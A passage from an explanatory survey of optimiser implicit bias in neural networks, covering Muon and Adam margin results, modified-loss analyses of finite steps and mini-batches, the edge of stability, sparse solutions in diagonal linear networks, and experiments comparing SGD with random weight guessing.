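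We can also look for each optimiser's preference in the weights of trained networks. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) trained two language models with 561 million parameters on about 11 billion tokens, one with Adam and one with Muon, and tuned them to similar benchmark scores. They then measured stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, which is high when many singular values are of similar size. For example, it is 2 for diag(1/3, 1/3) and 1.25 for diag(0.4, 0.2). The Muon-trained model had a clearly higher stable rank in its attention layers. Zhang, Kim and colleagues found a similar difference in GPT-2 models, where AdamW left a few unusually large singular values and Muon's were more tightly clustered.

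These differences fit a preference for small spectral norms, which suggests that the early phase of training matters more here than Muon's Frobenius limit. They don't show that either optimiser maximised a margin, because steps with nearly equal singular values could easily build up such weights without approaching any limit.

Qu and colleagues also prove that, in a small regression problem, idealised Muon minimises the spectral norm while sign descent minimises the largest entry. The problem has only one training input, so Muon reaches the same solution as gradient descent, as in the two-weight example.

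### Small batches and the order of operations

The theorems so far assume that every step uses the whole training set. Batch size makes little difference for plain SGD, which earlier work proved has the same l2 limit if its steps are small enough. It matters more for sign descent and Muon because they discard the size of the gradient. In full-batch training, an example with a large m contributes almost nothing to the gradient. If each example gets its own step, the optimiser rescales that contribution to full size, so the example counts as much as the one with the smallest m.

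Sign descent with one example per step can fail to separate even two examples. Suppose both have the label +1, with features (2, −1) and (−1, 2). The weights (1, 1) classify both correctly, and full-batch sign descent from zero moves along (1, 1). With one example per step, sign descent moves along (1, −1) and then along (−1, 1). These steps cancel when the learning rate is fixed, so the weights return to zero after every epoch.

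In *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, Li, Tang and Zou (2026) proved that this problem is general. Their guarantee that these methods classify separable data correctly without momentum holds only if each step uses the full batch. Momentum helps because it averages the gradients before the optimiser discards their size. In the two-example case, a momentum coefficient of 0.9 gives a running average in which both entries usually have the right sign. In general, momentum brings the margin close to the largest possible in the relevant norm, and the remaining gap shrinks as the batch size or the momentum coefficient increases.

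They also considered variance reduction, which computes the full gradient once per epoch and uses it to correct each batch's gradient. With this correction, training converges to exactly the same classifier as full-batch training at any batch size, but convergence is slower. They also constructed data on which training with batches of one and no momentum converges to a different classifier.

Adam's averaging of squared gradients can also affect which classifier it converges to. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) showed that Adam with one example per step can stop favouring the l-infinity margin and, in an extreme case, converge to the classifier with the largest l2 margin, even without ε.

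Suppose every feature is +1 or −1. The gradient from a single example then has the same size in every coordinate. The running average of squared gradients is therefore also the same for every weight, and dividing by its square root no longer changes the relative sizes of their updates. In full-batch training, the gradients of different examples partly cancel before Adam squares them, so the coordinates can differ in size. Whether Adam converges to the l-infinity max-margin classifier therefore depends on the batch size and the value of ε, as well as on the update rule.

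### From linear classifiers to neural networks

Much of this theory extends to homogeneous networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by a positive number α multiplies its output by αᴸ for some fixed L. An L-layer ReLU network without bias terms is one example. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its parameters again lowers the loss without changing any prediction, so only their direction matters. The corresponding margin problem is to find the shortest parameter vector θ that gives every training example an m of at least 1.

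Lyu and Li proved in 2019 that, under gradient descent, any limiting direction of the parameters is a stationary point of this problem in the l2 norm, according to *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026). Tsilivis and colleagues later extended the result to steepest descent in any norm.

Gronich and Vardi cover methods with momentum. Muon converges to a stationary point for the largest spectral norm among the network's weight matrices, and Adam converges to one for the l-infinity norm. They also cover using Muon for some parameters and Adam for the rest, which is closer to how people use Muon. This combination leads to a mixed norm.

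The new results need strong assumptions. Gronich and Vardi analyse training with infinitely small steps and a falling learning rate. They use exact orthogonalisation for Muon, omit Adam's ε, and assume that the parameters converge in direction to a classifier with a positive margin. Their main theorems also require a smooth network, which excludes ordinary ReLU units but allows powers of them such as max(0, z)².

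Even when all these assumptions hold, training a network isn't guaranteed to find the largest margin, as it is for a linear classifier. The margin problem for a linear classifier is convex, so every stationary point is a best solution. The problem for a network usually isn't convex, and training can converge to a stationary point with a much smaller margin than the best one.

We can see this in a model with two parameters, a and b, and output a³x₁ + b³x₂. It is smooth and homogeneous with L = 3, and behaves like a three-layer network whose layers share their weights. With the single training example x = (2, 1) and y = 1, the shortest parameter vector (a, b) that gives an output of 1 is about (0.794, 0). But (0, 1) is also a stationary point, and it is a local optimum because any small change that keeps the output at 1 makes the vector longer.

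Gradient descent with very small steps can converge to either direction. If it starts from (0.2, 0.3), the first parameter eventually dominates and the direction converges to the better solution. If it starts from (0.1, 0.3), the second dominates and the direction converges to (0, 1), where the margin is half as large. The two trained models classify the new input (1, −1.5) differently. The starting point can permanently determine the result in a network, even with the same update rule and norm, whereas its influence eventually disappears in a linear classifier trained on the logistic loss.

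## From 2020: what finite steps and sampling noise add to gradient descent

Much of the theory so far treats training as a smooth path, which an optimiser would follow only if its steps were infinitely small. On a linear model with squared loss, gradient descent with finite steps ends at the same solution as the smooth path, as long as training converges. In a neural network, both the step size and the sampling noise can change which perfect fit the optimiser reaches.

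Researchers have explained the effect of finite steps in two ways. Some calculate a slightly different loss whose smooth downhill path matches training with small steps. Others study steps large enough to make training unstable, which is the normal case for full-batch gradient descent.

### The loss that gradient descent follows

Gradient flow is the smooth path that always heads straight downhill, at velocity −∇L. Gradient descent computes the slope once per step and uses it for the whole step, so it drifts away from gradient flow. Backward error analysis is a technique from numerical mathematics for finding another smooth path that passes through the points the discrete steps visit.

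Let H be the Hessian. Over a time η, gradient flow moves the weights by

−η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L

plus terms of order η³. Gradient descent moves them by −η∇L only. Adding −(η/2)H∇L to the velocity of the flow cancels the difference. Since 2H∇L is the gradient of ‖∇L‖², the corrected flow heads straight downhill on the modified loss

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

Barrett and Dherin (2020) derived this formula in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*. Discrete steps therefore act roughly like a penalty on steep regions of the loss, and larger steps make the penalty stronger.

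We can check the formula on L = ½w² with a step size of 0.2. Gradient descent multiplies w by 0.8 at every step. Gradient flow multiplies it by e^(−0.2), or 0.819, over the same time. Gradient flow on the modified loss, ½w² + 0.05w² = 0.55w², multiplies it by e^(−0.22), or 0.803. The correction removes almost nine tenths of the gap between gradient flow and gradient descent.

The penalty is zero at every perfect fit, because the gradient is zero there, so it can't rank perfect fits directly. But it changes the path training takes, which can lead to a different fit. Barrett and Dherin also point out that the penalty doesn't help training escape from a local minimum.

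Their simplest example is a model with output w₁w₂x. With x = 1 and y = 1, it has the same loss as the two-weight network that illustrated the rescaling objection, ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², so the sharpness of a perfect fit is again w₁² + w₂². Gradient flow keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, but a step of gradient descent multiplies it by

1 − η²(w₁w₂ − 1)²

so moderate steps make the two weights more equal for as long as there is an error to correct. The table shows where training ends when it starts from (3, 1).

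| Step size | Final weights | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | (2.85, 0.35) | 8.25 |
| 0.1 | (2.79, 0.36) | 7.94 |
| 0.2 | (2.49, 0.40) | 6.35 |
| 0.3 | (1.28, 0.78) | 2.25 |

Larger steps lead to flatter solutions. But all four compute the same function, so the change can't improve generalisation here.

Evidence about generalisation has to come from larger networks. Barrett and Dherin found that higher learning rates were associated with flatter solutions and lower test error on MNIST and CIFAR-10. As a control, they added the penalty explicitly to a ResNet's loss, which also raised test accuracy. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses their formula to calibrate a method that estimates implicit regularisation from training runs. If the method works, it should recover the known coefficient.

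### Small batches and momentum

SGD uses a different batch for each step. Suppose an epoch has m batches, and L_k is the loss on batch k. In *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) showed that, averaged over the possible orders of the batches, SGD stays close to gradient flow on

L + (η/4m) Σ‖∇L_k‖²

This equals the full-batch formula plus a penalty on disagreement between the batches:

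L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4m) Σ‖∇L_k − ∇L‖²

For example, if a model with one weight has two batches with gradients 3 and −1, the full gradient is 1. The full-batch penalty is η/4 times 1, while the SGD penalty is η/4 times 5, the average of 9 and 1. SGD therefore favours paths on which the batches have similar gradients. When batches are small and their gradients vary widely, the penalty's strength is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so raising both by the same factor leaves it unchanged.

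Random order isn't essential to this effect. Smith and colleagues showed that going through a fixed list of batches forwards and then backwards gives the same correction as averaging over all orders. This fits Geiping and colleagues' finding that SGD did almost as well without shuffling. (The penalty that they added to full-batch training came from this theory.)

The main weakness is the assumption that mη, the learning rate times the number of batches, is small. With 390 batches per epoch, as on CIFAR-10, and a learning rate of 0.1, mη is 39. Smith and colleagues call the approximation extreme. Their experiments give it some support, because adding the penalty explicitly at a low learning rate recovered the test accuracy of a higher one.

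According to *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks* (2026), Ghosh and colleagues (2023) found that momentum with coefficient β multiplies the penalty by (1 + β)/(1 − β), compared with plain gradient descent that moves equally fast overall. At the usual β = 0.9, the factor is 19.

### Adam can favour steep regions

For Adam, the sign of the correction depends on the settings. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2023), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, analysed full-batch training and found a modified loss with the l1 norm of the gradient in place of the squared l2 norm. When ε is negligible, it is

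L + (η/2)[(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) − (1 + β₂)/(1 − β₂)]‖∇L‖₁

Adam follows the slope of this loss after dividing each coordinate by the size of its gradient. With the default settings, the two fractions are 19 and 1,999, so the coefficient of the l1 norm of the gradient is −990η. Because the coefficient is negative, Adam's path favours steep regions. With β₂ = 0.95, a common choice for language models, the coefficient is only −10η. It is zero when β₁ = β₂ and positive when β₁ is larger, in which case the term penalises steep regions.

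The reward arises because Adam averages squared gradients over many steps. When a coordinate's gradient has been shrinking, this average is too large, so Adam takes shorter steps than it would with the current gradient, and it takes longer steps when the gradient has been growing. The effect resembles a force towards large gradients. If ε is much larger than the gradients, the average no longer matters, and the correction becomes the same penalty as for gradient descent with momentum.

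Cattaneo and colleagues trained ResNets, simple convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with full-batch Adam. Networks generalised worse at settings where the theory predicted a stronger reward, which they suggest may partly explain reports that adaptive methods generalise badly. But the analysis is an approximation that assumes small steps. At β₂ = 0.999, the average covers roughly 1,000 steps. Over that many steps, a weight could move by about 1 at the default learning rate, which isn't small for most networks.

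Cattaneo and Shigida (2026) extended the analysis to small batches in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*. Noise adds a term that penalises the l1 norm and can reverse the effect of β₂. The batch size at which the effect reverses depends on the noise scale, which is the total variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the full gradient. With β₁ = 0.9, they predict that raising β₂ favours flatter regions if the batch is much smaller than twice the noise scale, and sharper ones if it is much larger. The default settings therefore suit small batches, while β₁ = β₂ suits large ones.

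Their experiments agree with the predicted direction. They trained a small transformer on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, until it overfitted. A higher β₂ mostly improved its best validation score with small batches and worsened it with large ones. In a 280-million-parameter language model trained on about 25 billion tokens without repetition, the effect of β₂ on sharpness also reversed between a small and a large batch size. The second experiment is more relevant to current language models, though it measured sharpness on held-out text rather than the gap between training and test performance.

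### The stability limit

Modified losses describe gradient descent with small steps. Larger steps can make it oscillate, which no smooth downhill path does. For the loss ½Sx², with curvature S, each step of size η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If S is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, so x changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent therefore cannot settle into a minimum with curvature above 20.

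In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) illustrate the limit with a curvature of 20. With a step size of 0.09, each step multiplies x by −0.8, and after ten steps x has shrunk to about a tenth of its starting size. With a step size of 0.11, each step multiplies x by −1.2, and after ten steps x has grown about sixfold.

The modified loss becomes inaccurate well before this limit. At ηS = 1.9, gradient descent multiplies x by −0.9 at each step, so it converges slowly. The flow on the modified loss would multiply x by 0.025 over the same step and converge almost immediately.

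The step size can therefore select solutions more directly. With several weights, the limit applies to the sharpness, so gradient descent can't normally settle at a perfect fit whose sharpness exceeds 2/η. In the table above, a step size of 0.3 excludes sharpness above 6.67. This rules out the solution that gradient flow reaches, which has a sharpness of 8.25, so training continues to a much flatter one.

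### Training at the edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues found that full-batch gradient descent usually reaches this limit, even without an overly large step size. While training is stable, the sharpness of a neural network tends to keep rising, which they call progressive sharpening. Once it passes 2/η, the weights start to oscillate along the direction of greatest curvature, but training doesn't diverge. The sharpness stays at or just above 2/η, and the loss jumps up and down while falling in the long run. They named this regime the edge of stability.

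In one experiment, they trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With a step size of 0.01, the sharpness rose to about 200 and stopped there, as the formula predicts. When they cut the step size to 2/300 partway through training, the sharpness rose again to 300. The first rise therefore stopped because of the step size, not because the network had finished sharpening.

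Gradient descent can need far more steps if it has to avoid the edge of stability. When a VGG network was trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set with a close approximation to gradient flow, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. To remain stable along that path, gradient descent would need a step size below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps to finish. With a step size of 0.16, it finished in 329 steps. That step size limits the sharpness to about 12.5, less than a hundredth of the peak under gradient flow.

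The pattern held for many architectures, including a transformer on WikiText-2, and for both squared loss and cross-entropy. With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually falls at the end of training as the network's predictions become confident. Progressive sharpening is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. Standard momentum raises the limit to (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η at β = 0.9. These experiments show that the step size controls sharpness, but Cohen and colleagues do not claim that lower sharpness improves generalisation.

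With small batches, the sharpness doesn't settle at a value predictable from the learning rate alone, although large steps and small batches both tend to lower it. Batch sharpness, the curvature along the directions of the batch gradients, may be a more suitable measure. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) credits Andreyev and Beneventano (2025) with showing that SGD trains near a limit on batch sharpness.

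### How oscillation lowers sharpness

On a quadratic loss, the oscillation would grow until training diverged. In a neural network, the curvature of the loss depends on the weights, and the oscillation pushes the weights towards flatter regions.

In a valley with loss ½S(y)x², x is the position across the valley, y is the position along it, and S(y) is the curvature across it. The slope along the valley is ½S′(y)x². If x swings between −0.2 and 0.2, the slopes across the valley cancel on average, but the slopes along it add up because x² is 0.04 on both sides. Gradient descent therefore moves along y towards lower curvature until the valley is wide enough for the swings to die down.

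Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) used this mechanism to predict the whole training path in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*. A central flow is a smooth path that averages out the oscillations but keeps their effect on the weights. For gradient descent with one unstable direction, it follows the slope of the loss plus ½σ² times the slope of the sharpness, where σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. At the edge, σ² must be just large enough to cancel progressive sharpening, which determines its value without fitting.

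Gradient descent at the edge therefore behaves like gradient flow constrained to regions where the sharpness is at most 2/η. When moving downhill would raise the sharpness above this limit, the flow removes the part of the movement that raises it and keeps the rest. The learning rate determines both the speed of training and which regions the optimiser can enter.

The researchers compared central flows with real training runs on six architectures. The flows stayed close to the actual weights for long periods, while ordinary gradient flow moved away from them once training reached the edge of stability. The networks and data sets were small (1,000 CIFAR-10 images or a number-sorting task) because calculating a central flow takes a lot of computation. The flows became less accurate at high learning rates and were somewhat less accurate with cross-entropy. The derivation is informal and covers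 only full-batch training, and progressive sharpening remains unexplained. *Edge Flow* (2026) refines the model to also reproduce how sharpness first overshoots the limit and then swings back.

In the same experiments, gradient flow on Barrett and Dherin's modified loss, which includes the gradient penalty, matched the path of gradient descent slightly better than plain gradient flow did while training was stable, when plain gradient flow was already a good approximation. Both failed at the edge of stability, where most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow arises, so the penalty explains little of that difference.

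Cohen and colleagues also found a confounder in experiments that add the penalty explicitly. Penalising (τ/4)‖∇L‖² lowers the stability limit from 2/η to

(√(1 + 4τ/η) − 1)/τ

Suppose the real step size is 0.01 and the penalty imitates a step size of 0.1, so τ = 0.1. The limit then falls from 200 to about 54. A network might generalise better because of this stricter limit rather than the penalty's direct effect, so the successes of explicit penalties are weaker evidence for the modified-loss theory than they seem.

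### Why Adam can end at sharper solutions

Because Adam rescales each coordinate, its stability depends on the curvature after the same rescaling. In *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) call the largest rescaled curvature the preconditioned sharpness. When they trained networks with full-batch Adam at β₁ = 0.9, it typically rose to the stability limit of 38/η and stayed there. For seven other optimisers, including RMSProp, AdaGrad and AdamW, it settled at or just above each optimiser's own limit.

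The ordinary sharpness could still rise. When Adam becomes unstable, its oscillations produce large gradients, which increase the running average of squared gradients and so shorten the next steps. These shorter steps restore stability, so Adam can continue into a region of higher curvature. If Adam's denominators double, for example, it can remain stable at twice the ordinary sharpness. Gradient descent has a fixed step size, so it can regain stability only by moving somewhere flatter.

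Adam sometimes did the same at high learning rates. The researchers trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 to a training loss of 0.1 and found sharper solutions when either η or β₂ was small. They suggest the outcome may depend on how quickly the denominators adapt compared with how quickly the weights move.

They then compared full-batch Adam with momentum gradient descent on two networks, plotting the final sharpness against the number of steps that training took. At the same training speed, Adam ended at a much sharper solution. Sampling noise can't explain this difference, since these runs used the full training set. But they warn against concluding that Adam always finds sharper solutions, because momentum with a small learning rate ended at sharper ones than Adam with a large learning rate. The sharpness of the solution therefore depends on both the optimiser and its settings.

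Central flows explain why the learning rate matters even for a method that adjusts its own steps. For a simplified RMSProp with one shared step size, the actual step size at the edge of stability settles at 2/S, where S is the current sharpness, whatever the learning rate. The learning rate affects only the strength of the sharpness penalty. A higher rate often slows progress at first, but it leads to flatter regions where the optimiser can take larger steps.

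The evidence conflicts on how β₂ affects generalisation. Cattaneo and colleagues' theory and experiments associate a higher β₂ with worse generalisation in full-batch training, but the wide ResNets in the 2022 study generalised better with a higher one. The two studies used different networks and data. The theory also assumes small, stable steps, so it may not apply to the ResNets, which trained at the edge of stability.

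The measure of sharpness that training reduces can also depend on the optimiser. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) shows that, close to a perfect fit, when random noise in the labels keeps the weights moving, Adam lowers the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries. Earlier work had found that SGD lowers the plain sum under the same kind of noise. If one solution has diagonal entries (4, 0) and another has (1.5, 1.5), the plain sums are 4 and 3, so SGD favours the second. The sums of square roots are 2 and about 2.45, so Adam favours the first.

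*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) trains one network with many optimisers and learning rates, and finds that loss and sharpness follow nearly the same course until training approaches the edge. This can't hold for every update rule, because sign descent and gradient descent take different paths from the first step in the two-weight linear example. But the result suggests that, for methods that differ mainly in how they average past gradients, the choice of optimiser starts to matter only near the edge.

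*The Road Taken* (2026) found that measured sharpness ranged from 0.79 to 21.07 times the limit predicted by the usual formula, depending on the optimiser and learning rate. The paper proposes a corrected measure that removes most of these differences.

### Sparse solutions in diagonal linear networks

The results on sharpness say little about which function a network learns. Diagonal linear networks are simple enough for theorists to prove what happens to the function itself. Such a network has two weights for each feature, uⱼ and vⱼ, and its output is

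Σ uⱼvⱼxⱼ

It can represent the same functions as an ordinary linear model, with uⱼvⱼ in place of a single weight, but it learns them differently.

If both weights in a pair start at the same value α, they stay equal, and each step of gradient descent on one example multiplies them by 1 − ηrxⱼ, where r is the error. Larger weights therefore grow by larger amounts. If α is small, the weights on the features that reduce the error fastest become much larger than the others, and the solution is sparse, with most features' weights near zero. Cattaneo and colleagues cite a proof by Woodworth and colleagues (2020) that gradient flow reaches the solution with the smallest l1 norm when training starts from very small weights, and the one with the smallest l2 norm when it starts from very large ones.

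The table uses the same training example as before, x = (2, 1) with the answer 1. The perfect fit with the smallest l1 norm is (0.5, 0).

| Training | Starting value α | Learned weights (u₁v₁, u₂v₂) | Output on (1, −1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 0.5 | (0.352, 0.297) | −0.09 |
| Gradient flow | 0.1 | (0.466, 0.068) | 0.36 |
| Gradient flow | 0.01 | (0.496, 0.007) | 0.49 |
| Gradient descent, step size 0.4 | 0.1 | (0.457, 0.086) | 0.33 |

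Changing the starting value alone can change the predicted class, and sampling noise has much the same effect as a smaller starting value. Suppose noise alternately multiplies a weight by 1.1 and 0.9. The factors average 1, but their product is 0.99, so the weight shrinks by 1 per cent every two steps. The gradient restores the weights that the model needs to fit the data, while the rest keep shrinking.

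*Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021) proves that a continuous-time model of SGD reaches the solution that gradient flow would reach from smaller starting weights, which is sparser. The effect is stronger when the loss converges slowly, because the noise lasts until the network fits the data perfectly and every batch gradient is zero. HaoChen and colleagues (2021) had shown a related preference for sparse solutions when the noise comes from random changes to the labels.

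Large steps can prolong this phase. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) describes a schedule that starts with a learning rate too high for the loss to reach zero. The loss levels off while the noise keeps shrinking the weights on irrelevant features. Lowering the learning rate then lets the network fit the data exactly, with the sparsest set of weights. This result holds under the usual conditions for sparse recovery, one of which is that a sparse solution exists.

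Without noise, large steps can have the opposite effect, as the last row of the table shows. At an error of −1, a step of 0.4 multiplies the first pair of weights by 1.8 and the second by 1.4. Gradient flow would multiply them by 2.23 and 1.49 over the same time. The discrete step slows the faster-growing feature more, so the weaker feature ends with a larger weight.

*(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) proves that training converges for realistic step sizes and characterises the solutions it reaches. In sparse regression, large steps consistently help SGD, but they can prevent full-batch gradient descent from finding the sparse solution. Both effects are strongest just below the step size at which training diverges. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) adds that the relative sizes of the starting weights also affect the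 solution. It also cites experiments in which large steps without noise didn't seem to be enough to produce sparse features.

A preference for sparse solutions lowers test error only if the true rule is sparse. If the true weights in the example were (1/3, 1/3), the correct output on (1, −1.5) would be −0.17. The fit from α = 0.5 would then give the right sign, and the sparser fits would give the wrong one.

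## 2020 to 2024: networks that fit the data without gradient descent

The theories so far explain how an optimiser can pick one perfect fit out of many, but not whether it needs to do so for the network to generalise well. If most perfect fits generalise well, almost any method that finds one will do. The volume hypothesis holds that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more of the weight space than those that don't. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), Scherlis and Belrose apply the idea to training, stating that the relative volumes of different regions are the main influence, apart from the loss, on which networks gradient descent produces.

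### Counting weight settings

A small diagonal network shows how a simple function can have more volume than a complicated one. Its output is u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂ + u₃v₃x₃, and each of its six weights is −1, 0 or 1, which gives 729 settings. Each pair of weights uᵢ and vᵢ has nine settings, and their product is 0 in five, 1 in two and −1 in two.

Suppose the training examples are (1, 0, 0) with the answer 1 and (0, 1, 1) with the answer 0. Three rules fit both examples. The table shows how many settings produce each rule in this network and in an ordinary linear model with one weight per feature.

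| Rule (weight on each feature) | Settings, diagonal network | Settings, linear model |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 | 1 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 1 |

If we pick a perfect fit at random, it is the simplest rule 76 per cent of the time in the diagonal network and 33 per cent in the linear model. The two models can represent the same three rules and we use no optimiser, so the difference comes from the architecture. Like the preference for sparse solutions, the diagonal network's preference for the simplest rule helps only if the true rule is simple.

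Gradient descent from very small weights also approaches (1, 0, 0) in both models. Finding a simple rule after training is therefore no evidence that the optimiser was responsible for it. To find out whether it was, we have to compare trained networks with randomly chosen networks that fit the same data.

### How often SGD finds each function

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) made this comparison one function at a time. They used two-class tasks and identified each network by the list of labels it gave to a fixed test set. Networks with different weights but the same list counted as the same function.

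They then estimated two probabilities for each function:

- The optimiser probability is how often training ends at that function. The researchers trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random starting weights, usually stopping at the first epoch without training errors, and counted how often each function appeared.
- The Bayesian probability is how often that function would appear if we drew weights at random and kept only the networks that fit the training data.

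Drawing random weights until the network fit the training data would take far too long, so Mingard and colleagues approximated the Bayesian probability. As the layers of a random network become infinitely wide, its outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, called a Gaussian process, which researchers can calculate from the architecture. For squared loss, they conditioned this distribution on the training labels, drew outputs for the test images and converted them into class predictions. For cross-entropy loss, they needed a further approximation.

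The two probabilities were similar for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, on data sets that included MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and film reviews. They were also similar when Adam, AdaGrad or RMSProp replaced SGD. The Bayesian probabilities of functions that fit the training data varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the most probable functions had low test error. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the architecture, not SGD, is the main reason these networks generalise.

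This is good evidence that optimisers mostly find functions with a large volume. But even a million training runs can't measure a frequency below about one in a million, so the direct comparison covers only the functions that training finds most often. Stopping at the first epoch without errors also leaves little time for the slow margin growth that the theorems on separable data describe. A Gaussian process is exact only for infinitely wide networks, so it only approximates real ones. Mingard and colleagues mention a 2020 study of finite-width networks that found larger differences between random sampling and SGD.

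They also found slight but measurable differences between optimisers, which they call second-order effects. Changing Adam's batch size shifted the probabilities too, but changing the learning rate could compensate. Gaps of a couple of percentage points in test accuracy, like those in the experiments on batch size and adaptive methods, could easily be second-order in this sense and still matter to someone choosing an optimiser.

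### Guessing weights until they fit

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested networks of finite width. Their simplest method, Guess and Check, draws every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and repeats until the network classifies all the training examples correctly. It uses no gradients and follows no path through weight space, so its chance of finding a particular perfect fit depends only on the volume that fit occupies in that space.

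The number of guesses needed rises extremely quickly with the amount of data. Labels chosen by coin flips match 32 training examples only once in about 4.3 billion tries, and a similar problem arises with random networks. In a talk on the paper, Chiang and colleagues describe using 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 and a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights. They showed that this network could fit all the training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images. Random guessing rarely found such solutions, though, and the networks it produced had test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

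The comparable results depend on how Chiang and colleagues grouped the networks. They normalised each layer's weights before calculating the loss, because scaling up the weights lowers the loss without changing any prediction. They then compared guessed and trained networks with similar losses. They acknowledge that SGD would look much better without this grouping, because most guessed networks had higher losses.

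Comparing only networks with similar normalised training losses hides part of the effect this experiment was meant to detect, although comparing models at equal training loss is usually fair. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, a low normalised loss mostly reflects a large margin. If SGD's contribution is to find perfect fits with larger margins, this comparison removes much of that contribution.

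Chiang and colleagues replaced guessing with two local searches for larger training sets and more classes. Pattern Search changes one weight at a time, and Random Greedy Search tries random changes to the best weights so far. Both generalised about as well as SGD. This is evidence that networks can generalise without gradients, but, as they say, it doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis. A local search moves through weight space step by step and may have an implicit bias of its own.

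### A better start for SGD

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that SGD had been at a disadvantage. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights between −1 and 1, the same range as the guessed weights. Such large weights give very large outputs, so a training image's contribution to the gradient almost vanishes as soon as the network classifies it correctly. Training practically stops once all the images are classified correctly, even if some lie very close to the decision boundary.

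Kaiming initialisation, a standard method, uses smaller starting weights in layers with more inputs. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNets on the same 16 MNIST images of zeros and sevens, and guessed weights at random until they had another 2,000 networks that fit the images.

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and Check | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
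| SGD, suitable starting weights | 96.3% |

Guess and Check did equally well with any scale of weights, since the scale doesn't affect the predicted class. With a suitable initialisation, SGD had an error rate of 3.7 per cent, compared with 17.2 per cent for random networks that fit the data perfectly. If most perfect fits were like the networks SGD found, random guessing would usually have found such networks too.

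Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already classified all 16 training images correctly. Test accuracy improved in almost every case and ended about as high as in ordinary training. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that the optimiser influences the solution, because the training error was zero both before and after SGD.

Random labelling would be right about half the time, so the architecture and the data gave Guess and Check about 33 points over chance without an optimiser. SGD added another 13.5 points, but it gained almost nothing over Guess and Check when its starting weights were too large. The extra accuracy therefore depends on a suitable starting scale as well as the update rule.

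### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein then asked why larger networks generalise better. They attributed the effect of an architectural change to the architecture if it appeared in both guessed and trained networks, and to SGD if it appeared only in trained ones.

They varied the width and depth of three types of network: LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet. Each task used two classes, with up to 32 training images for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR-10. For each setting and method, they produced 100 networks that fit the data, and they repeated this with four different training sets. SGD used batches of two images and ran for 60 epochs, without weight decay or augmentation.

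Increasing width improved performance with SGD but hardly affected it with Guess and Check. The probability that a random network fit the data perfectly also stayed about the same as width increased. Wider LeNet networks trained with SGD had clearly larger margins. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD.

Extra depth lowered the accuracy of guessed networks throughout. With SGD, accuracy fell or stayed the same, depending on the task. Random deep networks were also less likely than shallower ones to fit the data. Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture, though on easy tasks such as telling zeros from sevens, SGD could make up for it in LeNet. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks can do very well with enough data.

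SGD didn't find good weight settings for the narrowest networks when they were trained on only a few dozen images. Such settings existed, because the same networks fitted all their training images and generalised well when trained on 400. A different optimiser might find them with the smaller training sets, but comparing SGD with random guessing can't show whether it would.

### Why a random perfect fit can generalise at all

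Networks found by guessing weights until they fit the training data did worse on test data than networks trained with SGD. They still did much better than chance, even with far more weights than training examples.

Suppose a fraction p of all weight settings compute the true function. A setting with an error rate above t fits n independent training examples with a probability of at most (1 − t)ⁿ, which is below e^(−tn). On average, such bad fits therefore fill less than e^(−tn) of the weight space, while the good fits always fill at least p. The probability that a random perfect fit has an error rate above t is thus at most

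e^(−tn)/p

To bring this below δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ (log(1/p) + log(1/δ))/t

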